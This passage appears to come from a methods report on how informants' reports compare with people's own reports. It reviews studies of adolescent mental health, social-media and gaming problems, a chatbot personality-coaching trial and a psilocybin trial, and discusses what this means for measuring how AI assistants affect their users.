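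The plus and minus signs in the table are weak evidence for the model, because any three reports that all correlate positively will give a first component with the same sign for every report and two others with mixed signs. So Charamut and colleagues compared the scores with other measures. Trained raters watched the same interactions and judged how anxious each adolescent seemed. Their judgements correlated .51 with the trait score, .24 with the context score and almost zero with the perspective score, as the model predicts. The trait score explained 26% of the variance in the raters' judgements, and the context score explained another 6%.

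Also as predicted, parents reported more conflict at home when they had seen more problems than the strangers did, and when observers had seen more problems than the adolescents did. Adolescents who rated themselves as more troubled than others rated them said they felt more tense at rest.

These results support the model less than they seem to, because the measures were not independent. The strangers and the trained raters watched the same performances, the parents who reported conflict had also rated their children's problems, and the adolescents supplied both their own ratings and the reports of tension. A parent who takes a gloomy view of everything would report more symptoms and more conflict, which would produce much the same pattern even if the children behaved no differently at home than elsewhere. A stronger test would compare the scores with something that none of the three had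 reported or performed for the study, such as school attendance.

### Who reports more problems

Whether informants report more problems than the person they describe depends heavily on how researchers recruited the participants. In *The combined self- and parent-rated SDQ score profile predicts care use*, Vugteveen, de Bildt and colleagues (2020) studied 5,699 Dutch adolescents with the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which has 25 items about emotions, behaviour and relationships. The 1,293 adolescents from the general population reported more severe difficulties of most kinds than their parents did, whereas the parents of the 4,282 adolescents being assessed by mental health services reported more than their children did.

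Booth and colleagues suggest that parents of children in clinics may be more aware of their children's difficulties, since parents usually arrange the care. A teenager with a worried parent is more likely to reach a clinic than an equally troubled teenager whose parents have noticed nothing. Clinics therefore see an unusually large number of families in which parents give high ratings to their child's difficulties.

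Informants and users may also disagree because users hide things. *Comparing self-report and parental report of psychopathologies in adolescents* (Kuitunen-Paul, Eichler and colleagues, 2021) studied 70 German adolescents in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, who have good reasons to hide what they do. Parents' scores for aggressive behaviour were 22% higher than the adolescents' own, while the two groups' scores for anxiety, low mood and similar problems were almost identical. But the study included fewer than a third of the 223 families who had agreed to take part, mostly because the others did not return the questionnaires.

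Adults may show a similar reversal. Rescorla and colleagues found that adults reported more problems than the people who knew them did in all 14 societies. But in a Norwegian study of adults with serious mental illness, relatives rated the patients' recovery lower than the patients did. Israel, Ruud and Weimand (2023), in *Carer involvement in the assessment of personal recovery*, asked both groups to rate the patient's recovery from 0 to 4. In the 18 pairs they could match, patients gave an average of 2.84 for their inner recovery, which includes hope and purpose, and relatives gave 2.10. Patients may lack insight into their illness, or relatives may have lost hope after years of caring for them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and 18 pairs is a very small sample.

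A developer that surveys ordinary users and their relatives should expect the relatives to report fewer problems than the users do, and should not conclude from this that the assistant is harmless. Relatives who contact a company to complain are more like parents who bring a child to a clinic. They have already noticed something wrong, so their reports will look worse than those from a random sample, even if the assistant affects both groups of users in the same way.

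The gap can also change over time. Martinez and colleagues found that young people aged about 9 to 14 rated their own symptoms higher than caregivers and teachers did, and that the difference widened with age, possibly because older children spend more time out of adults' sight. Confiding in an assistant instead of family could have a similar effect.

### The same question with two answers

Booth and colleagues compared how 17-year-olds and their parents answered the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in the UK's Millennium Cohort Study, which follows people born around 2000. In 6,947 pairs, the adolescents' average score for emotional symptoms was 3.44 out of 10 when they rated themselves and 1.93 when their parents rated them. Parents also reported fewer conduct problems and fewer problems with other young people, and rated their children as kinder and more helpful than the children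 rated themselves. The gap in emotional symptoms was larger for daughters, and the gap in conduct problems was larger for sons. Parents' ratings differed more from their children's when the parents had more education.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. Parents rated whether their child was "nervous or clingy in new situations", while the adolescents rated only whether they were nervous, and few 17-year-olds are clingy. Booth and colleagues dealt with this by testing for measurement invariance, which is whether a questionnaire works the same way for two groups. They allowed for differences on the items that failed the test and still found a gap.

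De Los Reyes and colleagues want researchers to stop using these tests on reports from different informants. They argue that using the tests means assuming that differences between informants are irrelevant to what the questionnaire measures, even though a parent and a teenager may answer differently because they have seen different things. This is a good objection to treating every failed test as proof of bias. It is less persuasive for the item about clinging, where the parent and the teenager were answering different questions.

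The choice of reporter can change a study's conclusions as well as its averages. In the same cohort, parents and their 17-year-olds answered versions of the same questionnaire about the teenagers' emotional symptoms. Five measures of social position (parents' education, parents' occupation, household income, household wealth and neighbourhood deprivation) together explained about 4.1% of the differences in the parents' reports but only 0.6% of the differences in the teenagers' own. A researcher who asked only parents would conclude that poorer teenagers have noticeably worse mental health, while one who asked only teenagers would find hardly any difference.

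The parents' own mental health followed a similar social pattern to their reports about their children. Poorer parents may have seen their own distress in their children, or they may have noticed real problems that the teenagers didn't report. A Canadian study of immigrant families, *Neighbourhood and family correlates of immigrant children’s mental health*, similarly found that parents' distress and neighbourhood disorder were both associated with more problems in the children when parents reported the problems, but not when the children did.

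Informants and users could easily disagree in research on AI assistants. For example, partners might rate heavy users as more withdrawn, while the users' own ratings show no difference. The users may not have noticed the change, or their partners may resent the hours they spend on the assistant. Researchers who asked only one group would not discover the disagreement.

### Ways to combine reports

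A researcher with two or more reports on each person has to decide how to combine them. The simplest method is an "either" rule, which counts a problem as present if anyone reports it, or a "both" rule, which requires everyone to report it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose 50 of 1,000 users have a serious problem. Assume that the user's report and the informant's report each catch 60% of the real cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else, and that their mistakes are unrelated. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

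| Rule | Real cases flagged, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One report alone | 30 | 95 |
| Either report | 42 | About 180 |
| Both reports | 18 | About 10 |

The "either" rule makes sense when a missed case would be serious and a follow-up question takes little effort. The "both" rule is safer if a developer plans a drastic step, such as closing an account, but it misses most of the people who need help, including users who don't realise that anything is wrong. Those users are the main reason for asking informants.

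Averaging keeps more detail, because it uses the scores themselves instead of a yes or no. If *k* informants rate the same person and their ratings correlate *r* with one another on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their mean:

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three informants whose ratings correlate at .3, the reliability of their average rating is (3 × .3) ÷ (1 + 2 × .3) = .9 ÷ 1.6, or about .56. The same formula gives Connelly and Ones's figure of five to ten raters for a reliability of .80. A study also needs more users when its ratings are less reliable.

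The formula treats all disagreement between informants as error. That is reasonable for three friends who see a user in the same places, but it works badly for a partner and a colleague, who see the user in different ones. A user who scores 8 for irritability at home and 0 at work has the same average as a user who scores 4 in both places, even though the first user is much more irritable at home.

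Regression avoids this by keeping the reports separate. The researcher predicts an outcome, such as a later diagnosis, from the user's own report, then adds the informant's report and measures how much the prediction improves. This improvement is called the informant's incremental validity. *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist* used this method with young patients in Sweden. Alone, the parent's report and the young person's report each explained 24% of the variation in who had a depressive disorder. Together they explained 36%, so each added 12 percentage points to the other. The gain may be smaller outside a clinic, where fewer people are ill and fewer parents have been watching for symptoms.

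Latent-variable models, which are more elaborate, treat each report as a combination of the person's true level of a problem, which nobody can observe directly, and something peculiar to the reporter. Traditional versions treat the peculiar part as error, much as averaging does, but newer ones keep it as a separate score. Vugteveen and colleagues used a related method, which sorts people into groups, and found six common profiles in the adolescents' and parents' answers. The profile with no difficulties fitted 55% of adolescents in the general population and 5% of those in care. The other 45% of the general population had a profile with at least borderline difficulties, which is far too many to refer for treatment.

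Complex methods of combining informants' ratings may add little over simple ones. *Systematic Integration of Multi-Informant Externalizing Ratings in Clinical Settings*, by Aitken, Plamondon and colleagues, compared several methods on 2,264 young people referred to a Canadian hospital. Each method used ratings of hyperactivity, defiance and similar behaviour to predict how impaired patients were, whether they had more than one diagnosis, and how often they came to the hospital. A plain regression with a separate score for each informant predicted impairment better than taking the highest rating or using latent-variable models, and did at least as well on the other two outcomes.

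Parents had an advantage in predicting impairment because they also rated it. The hospital's records give a fairer comparison. Parents' and teachers' ratings predicted whether a patient had several diagnoses, but the young people's own ratings did not. Parents' and young people's ratings helped predict the number of hospital visits, and teachers' ratings added nothing significant. Merging the three sets of ratings into one score would have hidden these differences.

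## What social-media research shows about parents' and users' reports

Researchers have asked parents and teenagers matching questions about social media and video games. These studies are more relevant to the developer of an AI assistant than studies using general questionnaires about mood and behaviour, because they test whether someone can recognise a problem in how a person close to them uses software. Nearly all the users are children or teenagers and nearly all the informants are parents, so the findings apply better to young people living at home than to adults.

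### A questionnaire for parents

In *Assessing Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents by Parental Ratings*, Austermann, Thomasius and Paschke (2021) tested a questionnaire for parents about problematic social media use, a pattern that resembles addiction. They adapted it from a questionnaire for young people, and their data came from an online survey of families' media use that a German market research company ran in September 2019. Both versions have nine yes-or-no questions about the past year, such as whether the child has neglected hobbies for social media or has tried and failed to cut down. Five or more yeses count as problematic use.

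The sample was 961 children aged 10 to 17 who used social media at least once a week, with one parent each. Parents' and children's scores correlated .68, far above the .28 that is typical for two people's reports of a child's problems. Austermann and colleagues also measured how well the parents' answers reproduced the children's. At the cut-off of five, the parents' answers flagged 74.8% of the children whose own answers flagged them (the sensitivity) and cleared 89.0% of the children whose own answers cleared them (the specificity). The parents' answers flagged 179 children in all, and together these figures imply the following table:

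| | Parent's answers flag the child | Parent's answers do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Child's own answers flag them** | 86 | 29 |
| **Child's own answers do not** | 93 | 753 |

Parent and child gave the same verdict in 839 families, or 87.3%. Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would match in 73.9% of families. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (87.3 − 73.9) ÷ (100 − 73.9), or .51, which researchers usually call moderate.

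The 93 children in the bottom-left cell may have had problems that their parents noticed and they denied, or they may equally have been ordinary teenagers with worried parents. The study can't distinguish the two because it used the child's own answers as the standard of truth. That standard counts a parent as wrong for correctly spotting a problem that the child denies, and as right for missing a problem that the child also misses.

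Austermann and colleagues wanted a parent questionnaire partly because young people may deny their symptoms. With a cut-off of five, it flagged 86 of the 115 children whose own answers flagged them, along with 93 other children. A cut-off of four would have flagged about 101 of the 115, but also about 165 others. They chose five partly to reduce these "false positives", which makes sense only if the children were mostly telling the truth.

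The survey's other measures don't settle the matter. Parents' scores correlated .35 with children's reports of difficulty controlling their emotions, but only .10 with poor grades and .08 with days absent from school or work. Grades and absences depend less on anyone's opinion, although the children reported these too.

### Answering in the same room

The parents and children also didn't answer independently. The parent completed the first part of a 20-minute survey and the child completed the second. Austermann and colleagues told parents not to suggest answers, but children could ask them what a question meant, and the researchers couldn't tell who else was in the room. A parent looking on could make a child's answers more like the parent's own, or make the child less willing to admit to anything.

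Agreement was much lower in a Chinese study in which parents and adolescents answered in separate places. Cong, van Geel and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Problematic Social Media Use*, used the same nine questions with 264 adolescents, who answered in a quiet room at school, and 234 parents, who answered at home. In three rounds, six months apart, the correlations between parents' and adolescents' answers were .36, .23 and .22. The setting may not explain the whole difference. The studies also took place in different countries, and Cong and colleagues used rank correlations because most people scored low.

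A Japanese study of gaming suggests that a high correlation can also hide a lot of disagreement. For *Parent–child discrepancies in screening for Internet Gaming Disorder* (2026), Tateno, Shimode and colleagues gave matching questionnaires to 58 young psychiatric outpatients and their parents, and told them to answer separately in the waiting area. The scores correlated .61. But the parents' answers flagged 24 patients and the patients' own answers flagged five. Only four patients were flagged by both, and agreement beyond chance was low (kappa = .16).

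The two results are compatible because adding a constant to one set of scores doesn't change its correlation with the other. If every parent gave a score two points higher than the child did, the correlation would be perfect, but many more of the parents' scores than the children's would pass the cut-off. Parents in the study scored their children 3.8 out of 9 on average, and the children scored themselves 2.7.

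Parents and patients nevertheless gave similar figures for time spent gaming, about four hours on a weekday. Tateno and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagreed about when gaming becomes a problem. The man with the business plan and his wife might likewise agree that he spends three hours a night with the assistant, even if she considers it an obsession and he considers it work.

### What clinicians found

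Deciding who is right requires a judgement from someone outside the family. *Discordance between self-report and clinical diagnosis of Internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (Jeong, Yim and colleagues, 2018) compared Korean teenagers' answers with clinical interviews and found that self-reports missed 44% of cases. Austermann and colleagues cited this result to justify their parent questionnaire, but it concerns games, not social media.

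Pupils used a school computer to answer nine yes-or-no questions about gaming, with about 30 of them in the room. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists who had not seen the answers then interviewed pupils one at a time and diagnosed 45 with gaming disorder. The questionnaire had flagged 25 of these pupils and missed 20, or 44%. It had also wrongly flagged 22 of the 228 pupils without the disorder, or 9.6%.

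The 20 missed pupils resembled the other diagnosed pupils in anxiety, aggression and self-esteem, but reported gaming for 96 minutes on a weekday, compared with 215 for the others. Jeong and colleagues think many were understating how much they played. Some were not trying, and four had ticked the same number for every item on another questionnaire. Korean pupils also have a reason to hide gaming, because the government surveys several year groups annually and steers those it classes as high-risk towards an intervention. A user who feared that a company would restrict his account might be just as guarded.

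This is good evidence that a questionnaire can miss many real cases. It is weaker evidence for asking parents, because the clinicians got their information from the same pupils. When a professional interviewed them alone and asked follow-up questions, pupils revealed problems they had not reported on a school computer. The diagnoses could also be wrong, because only one clinician interviewed each pupil and experts have not firmly established how many symptoms should count as a disorder.

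The Korean error rates also suggest that a large share of the 93 German children flagged only by their parents probably had no disorder. If the German children's own answers were wrong equally often, the 115 children flagged by those answers would include about 27 real cases and 88 false alarms, and the answers would have missed only about 22 other real cases. Even if parents had spotted all 22, the remaining 71 of the 93 would be false alarms. This estimate is rough. With a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, the lowest that Jeong and colleagues consider plausible, the children's answers would have missed about 48 cases, which would still leave at least about 45 false alarms among the 93.

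A direct test would compare parents' ratings with clinicians' diagnoses, and neither the German nor the Korean study had both. Some researchers doubt that parents' ratings would be accurate. *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth* interviewed young people but not their parents, on the grounds that children with gaming problems often deceive their parents about how much they play, and that parents can't see cravings or a feeling of having lost control. In the German parent questionnaire, the question about trying and failing to cut down fitted least well with the other eight, perhaps because parents rarely see a private attempt to stop.

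But parents in clinics tend to report more gaming problems than their children do, as they did in Japan. Among the German psychotherapy patients aged 11 to 17 in *Estimated Prevalence of Unreported IGD Cases*, 14.0% had gaming disorder according to their parents and 4.0% according to themselves. The researchers think the true rate probably lies in between, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed without clinical interviews for gaming disorder.

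In a newer Chinese study, *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists used interviews with adolescents and their families about social media and gaming. When a parent and an adolescent disagreed about hours of use, the psychiatrists checked the screen-time record on the adolescent's phone. A developer could use its logs in the same way, though only to settle disagreements about hours.

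### When one person reports everything

Studies of screen time often ask one person about both the use and the harm, which can create a false link between them. A mother who fills in a questionnaire after a row about phones may overstate both how long her son spends on his phone and how moody he is. If other parents are feeling more generous and understate both, heavy users will appear moodier in the data even if phones have no effect.

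A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that true screen time and true distress are unrelated, and that each varies between children with a variance of 1. Each parent adds a personal bias to both ratings, and this bias varies between parents with a variance of *v*. The two ratings will then correlate by:

*v* ÷ (1 + *v*)

If *v* is 0.25, the measured correlation is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.20, even though the true correlation is zero. If the son reports his screen time and his mother reports his distress, and their biases are unrelated, the false correlation disappears. It can return if they influence each other's answers, as members of the German families may have done.

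The same problem can arise when teenagers report both their social media use and their mental health. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, a study of more than 3,000 young people in the UK, found that those with a condition reported spending more time on social media. The researchers ask whether they really spent more time or only felt that they did.

Developers of AI assistants can avoid half of this problem by measuring use from their logs instead of asking people about it. The problem still affects surveys in which users describe both their use and their wellbeing, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users. It could also affect a study in which a wife rates both her husband's dependence on an assistant and his temper.

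### Caregivers and teenagers on screen time

*Associations between screen time and lower psychological well-being among children and adolescents* (Twenge and Campbell, 2018) analysed an American survey of 40,337 children aged 2 to 17, in which one caregiver per child answered every question. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, caregivers reported a past diagnosis of depression for 12.7% of those who used screens for seven or more hours a day and 5.3% of those who used them for one hour. They also rated the heavy users as harder to care for, by 0.61 standard deviations.

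The gap in diagnoses was 0.23 standard deviations. Shared-reporter inflation would produce a smaller gap in diagnoses than in opinions about how difficult a child is, because annoyance is more likely to affect a caregiver's opinion than to lead them to invent a diagnosis. However, differences on yes-or-no questions also tend to look smaller on this scale, so the comparison is only suggestive. Caregivers who already worry about screens may also be more likely to take a child to a doctor.

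*Differential Relationships of Child Anxiety and Depression to Child Report* (Fors and Barch, 2019) found little sign of inflation. It used data on 4,139 American children aged about 9 to 11. Parents rated the children's anxiety and depression, and both parents and children reported the children's screen time. The table shows how strongly screen time was linked to anxiety and depression, where 0 means no link, after adjustment for income, physical activity and other differences.

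| Who reported screen time | Link with parent-rated anxiety | Link with parent-rated depression |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, weekdays | .025 | .044 |
| Parent, weekends | .070 | .084 |
| Child, weekdays | .055 | .050 |
| Child, weekends | .060 | .066 |

If parents' biases had created the links, those in the top two rows should be clearly stronger than those in the bottom two. On average they are about the same, and all of them are tiny. The test isn't perfect, because parents gave one figure for all screen use while children answered separate questions about six kinds. Parents and children also agreed poorly about how much time the children spent on screens. For weekdays, the link between their reports was .18, with children reporting 198 minutes a day and parents 140.

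Other researchers still rely on users' own reports but collect them with time-use diaries, in which people record what they did during each part of a day. This should be more accurate than estimating a typical day from memory. In *Screens, teens, and psychological well-being*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed diary data on 17,247 adolescents from Ireland, the United States and the UK, and found little evidence that screen use was substantially linked to lower wellbeing.

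Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) replied that the analysis had hidden the link, for example by combining social media with television and girls with boys. In the British data, they found that heavy users of social media were about twice as likely as light users to be depressed, especially among girls. Diaries and ordinary questions about use gave similar results. If they are right, inaccurate memories of screen time do not explain the link, but the result could still depend on who rates wellbeing.

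They also objected that Orben and Przybylski had adjusted for parents' distress. A child's heavy screen use may distress a parent, and that distress may in turn harm the child, so adjusting for it could remove part of the real effect. Adjusting for informants' moods in a study of AI assistants carries the same risk. If the assistant has made users' partners unhappy, adjusting for the partners' mood would make the assistant look safer than it is.

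The British data come from the Millennium Cohort Study, the source of Booth and colleagues' paired ratings from parents and 17-year-olds. Researchers could therefore check whether a link with screen use appears in both sets of ratings. Recent work often still relies on one reporter:

- Yang, Opondo and colleagues (2026), in *Digital engagement and adolescent wellbeing*, compared the cohort's diaries at 14 with adolescents' ratings of their own difficulties at 17. Frequent digital users scored 0.59 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 40, than a more active group with moderate use. So did a group with low digital use and a lot of face-to-face socialising, by 0.62 points.
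- In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which followed 1,195 young Australians, those who reported more than two hours of social media a day were more likely to report many depressive symptoms a year later than those who reported less than one hour. The difference was 6.3 people in every 100.

Both studies measured use before the outcome, which helps establish which came first. This doesn't correct for respondents who consistently describe everything gloomily, although Yang and colleagues reduced that problem by adjusting for adolescents' own ratings at age 14.

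Cong and colleagues asked adolescents about abuse, neglect and other adversity in their lives, then tested whether it was linked to problematic social media use, as rated by the adolescents and by their parents. Adversity reported in the same round as the ratings had almost the same link with adolescents' ratings (0.29) as with parents' (0.30), so the adolescents' reporting style can't easily explain the link. Adversity reported six months earlier predicted the adolescents' ratings (0.17) but not the parents' (0.06). Cong and colleagues suggest that parents may not see the unmet emotional needs behind the use. However, the estimate for parents was imprecise, and the difference between 0.17 and 0.06 could be due to chance.

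### Switching off Facebook and Instagram

All of these studies observed how people already used technology. An experiment that changes their use can test cause and effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on leaving social media. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

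Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for the longer period and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. These effects are small, about equal to the average change if 4 in every 100 people moved one step on the scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

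Asking users about their own feelings was sensible, but participants knew they were in an experiment about leaving social media, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this risk by having everyone deactivate for at least a week, but could not eliminate it.

Friends or relatives could have provided a partial check, ideally as blinded informants, who don't know which group the user is in. A friend on Facebook, though, might have noticed that the account was missing for six weeks. An AI developer could keep informants blinded more easily, because a user's friends can't normally see which version of an assistant the user has.

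Informants could also have reported on behaviour that the three questions left out, such as whether the person was more patient at home or saw friends more often. According to tracking software on some participants' phones, people who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook cut their total app use by only about nine minutes a day. A husband whose wife left Facebook would probably not notice nine minutes, so any change he did see would more likely come from her mood than from extra time together.

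Reports from family and friends might have been most useful about young women. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than any other group defined by age and sex. Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation. Ratings from the women's roommates or parents would have tested the result again with different evidence.

Even an effect of that size could be detected only by averaging reports from many informants. Recruiting that many would have been hard, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment even without having to name an informant. If the informants had reported no improvement, Allcott and colleagues could not have told whether the women had overstated their recovery or their roommates had missed it.

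## Whether friends and relatives notice change: evidence from trials

The same uncertainty affects a trial that did ask friends and relatives, which tested PEACH (short for "personality coach"), a smartphone chatbot for people who wanted to change something about their personality. Friends and relatives reported less change than the users did. PEACH was far simpler than ChatGPT and its conversations were scripted, but the trial is the closest precedent for asking friends and relatives whether a chatbot has changed someone.

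Judging change in a trial like this is harder for informants than describing someone's personality. A friend who calls someone shy can draw on years of memories. To say that the same person has become less shy since March, the friend has to notice recent behaviour, remember how the person behaved before, and decide that the difference isn't just the result of a good week.

### The PEACH trial

Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) enrolled 1,523 people in a trial of three months of coaching by a chatbot, and reported the main results in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial's protocol. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, saw their results and picked one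 of nine goals, such as becoming more outgoing, more conscientious, or less prone to anxiety and low mood. Every morning and evening, the chatbot messaged them. It suggested small tasks, such as tidying part of the flat each day, and asked them to reflect on their successes and failures.

Participants also sent a link to at least three close friends, relatives or partners. These observers rated the participant's personality before and after the coaching, and again three months later. The table gives the changes from before to after the coaching as Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary).

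| Participants' goal | Change in their own ratings | Change in observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| To raise a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| To lower a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

Observers reported about two-thirds as much change as participants did when participants wanted to raise a trait, and less than two-fifths as much when they wanted to lower one. A study needs four times as many people to detect a change that is half as large. If both kinds of rating are equally precise, a study using observers' ratings would therefore need about twice as many people as one using self-ratings to detect the increases, and seven times as many to detect the decreases.

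The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers worked, notes that the people trying to lower a trait mostly wanted to become less emotionally vulnerable, a change that is hard for others to see. This fits Vazire's finding that people judge their own anxiety better than their friends do.

### What the waiting list did and didn't test

Stieger and colleagues made a randomly chosen group wait a month before starting the coaching. People who received the coaching reported more change than those still waiting, so it probably affected how participants rated themselves.

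The observers' results have no waiting-list comparison. Under the protocol, participants on the waiting list rated themselves every week, but nobody asked their observers for a rating at the end of the wait. The 0.35 is therefore a before-and-after change, and could include the effects of a new season or of answering the same questionnaire a second time.

Some observers probably also knew the participant's goal, because in the first week the chatbot asked participants to tell one to three friends or relatives about it and keep them updated. A mother who knows that her son is trying to be tidier may rate him as tidier after seeing one clean kitchen.

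An extra questionnaire for observers at the end of the waiting period would have shown whether their ratings rose without coaching. The mother's hopes could still have influenced her ratings, because she would have known whether the coaching had started.

### Observers described people well but reported little change

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, looked more closely at the 552 participants who filled in the second questionnaire, 36% of those who had started. For 342 people, at least one observer had given ratings more than once. They analyzed the three most popular goals and split each into three narrower traits.

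The table shows four of the nine. The "starting gap" is how far people with the relevant goal differed from the other participants at the start, and the "change" is how far they had moved three months after the coaching ended. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Starting gap, own ratings | Starting gap, observers | Change, own ratings | Change, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 1.20 | 0.99 | −0.89 | −0.31 (not significant) |
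| Productiveness | −1.23 | −0.88 | 0.93 | Not significant |
| Sociability | −1.11 | −0.60 | 1.00 | Not significant |
| Assertiveness | −0.40 | −0.48 | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.40 |

Observers could tell who was anxious or unproductive at the start. Their ratings were also better than participants' own at predicting who would finish the study. People who finished scored higher on conscientiousness than those who dropped out, by 0.29 in observers' ratings and 0.15 in self-ratings.

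Yet observers reported a significant change only in assertiveness, which the participants themselves did not report. This result may be a fluke, because Olaru and colleagues tested observers' ratings of nine traits at two later dates, and 18 tests will produce about one false positive on average.

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. When a researcher subtracts an early rating from a later one, most of what is stable about the person cancels out, while the errors in both ratings remain. If each rating has reliability *R*, and the two ratings correlate *r* with each other, then:

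reliability of the change = (*R* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

Observers' ratings of conscientiousness in the PEACH trial had a reliability of .77. If the early and late ratings correlated .65 (an assumed figure), the change between them would have a reliability of (.77 − .65) ÷ (1 − .65), or about .34. A change in a friend's rating is therefore much weaker evidence about a user than the rating itself.

### Three explanations for the gap

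The PEACH trial had too few observers' ratings to rule out moderate changes. Among people who wanted to become more outgoing, only 54 had an observer's rating at the last date. The assertiveness result (*d* = 0.40, *p* = .019) implies a standard error of about 0.17, so a change had to reach about 0.33 to be significant. A real change of that size would have had only an even chance of being significant. The fall of 0.31 in anxiety may therefore be real. The earlier analysis grouped together everyone who wanted to raise a trait, which probably explains why it found a significant change where the later one mostly didn't.

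Participants may also have overstated how much they had changed, since they had spent weeks working towards a goal while the app showed them their progress. The figures for sociability are the most suspect, because a rise of a full standard deviation is very large and other people can see how sociable someone is. Vazire and Mehl's recordings of students suggested that informants knew better than the students themselves how much time the students spent with others.

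But participants reported improvement in only some areas. Those who wanted to feel less anxious and low said they had become more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, but were not sad any less often. People who were only trying to please the researchers would probably have said they were sad less often too.

The third possibility is that participants changed and their friends missed it. Olaru and colleagues point out that most observers were very close to the participants and may have known them for years, so they may have dismissed new behaviour as a passing phase. Participants may also have changed mainly around people other than their observers. Most of those who wanted to be more outgoing were single, and a man who has started talking to strangers at parties may still be quiet with his parents.

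Observers reported 39% as much change in anxiety as participants did at the end of the coaching and 35% as much three months later. If observers were merely slow to notice change, this gap should have narrowed, but there is little sign that it did. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some narrowing, and three more months may not be long enough to change an opinion formed over twenty years.

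Olaru and colleagues suggest asking people who met the participant recently and see them often, such as new friends at university. Such people have less of an old impression to revise. In a study of AI assistants, though, a new friend can't say whether a user was already withdrawn before starting to use the assistant.

The protocol also provided for collecting data from participants' phones, including calls, locations and nearby devices, which could have helped to separate the explanations. If the newly "sociable" participants were calling and meeting more people, their friends had missed something, but if the phone data hadn't changed, the participants had probably exaggerated.

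These findings all concern changes that people wanted and were working on. If an assistant slowly made someone more irritable, the user would have no goal or progress display, and might not notice the change at all. There would then be no reason to expect self-reports to show more change than informants' reports. The PEACH results are little help in predicting which would show more, but they suggest that informants will miss modest changes over a few months.

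### Telephone interviews in a psilocybin trial

Observers' reports gave clearer evidence in a Johns Hopkins University trial published in 2018. It tested psilocybin, the compound in "magic mushrooms", in 75 healthy volunteers interested in developing their spiritual lives. All of them took up meditation and related practices and had two psilocybin sessions about a month apart. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of three groups, which differed in dose and in how much help they got with the spiritual practices.

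At the start, each participant named three adults who expected to stay in contact with them, such as relatives, friends or colleagues. An interviewer telephoned these observers about a week after the participant joined, again three to four weeks after the last session, and once more at six months. The observers rated the participant from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities:

- inner peace, patience, humour, mental flexibility, optimism and self-confidence
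- perceptiveness and caring, concern for others, and expression of positive emotions
- forgiveness of others and forgiveness of themselves
- anxiety and angry outbursts, which counted against the total

At the first interview, the observers judged the previous three months. Later they judged only the last several weeks, which directs attention to recent behaviour better than a general question about what someone is like. The researchers added up the 13 ratings and averaged the change in the total across each participant's observers. They also asked the participants how much their behaviour had improved because of the sessions. These were the results at six months:

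| Group | Time with the study's guides | Change in observers' total | Participants' own rating of improved behaviour, as % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low dose, standard support | 7 hours 20 minutes | 3.24 | 27 |
| High dose, standard support | 7 hours 20 minutes | 5.39 | 62 |
| High dose, high support | 35 hours | 9.20 | 78 |

Even the largest change is modest, since 9.20 points across 13 questions is about 0.7 of a point per question on a ten-point scale. But with 25 people in each group, observers' ratings still distinguished the high-support group from both of the others.

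The very-low-dose group in the first row served as a placebo comparison, which the PEACH observers' results lacked. Observers still reported an improvement in this group of more than four times its standard error, which is hard to explain by chance. Without this group, the researchers might have credited all 9.20 points to the high dose and the extra support, even though observers reported more than a third as much improvement in participants who received neither. Some of the improvement in the very-low-dose group may have been real, since these participants were meditating for about ten minutes a day.

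Participants' ratings showed a clearer effect of dose than observers' ratings did. Among people with standard support, those on the high dose rated their own behaviour as much more improved than those on the low dose did (62% against 27%). Observers' total scores for the two groups differed by 2.15 points, which was not statistically significant. That is about half a standard deviation of the change scores, and a trial with groups of 25 will fail to detect a difference of that size more than half the time.

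Observers' ratings of change seem to have followed participants' daily practices. The amount of meditation, journal-keeping and awareness practice explained 25% of the variation in these ratings, and the intensity of the mystical experience during the sessions added only 3%, which was not significant. For participants' own ratings of the benefits, daily practices explained 17% and the mystical experience added 54%. The researchers entered the daily practices into the calculation first, which favoured them because the two factors overlap. The contrast still makes sense, because a mystical experience is not visible to other people in the way that greater patience is.

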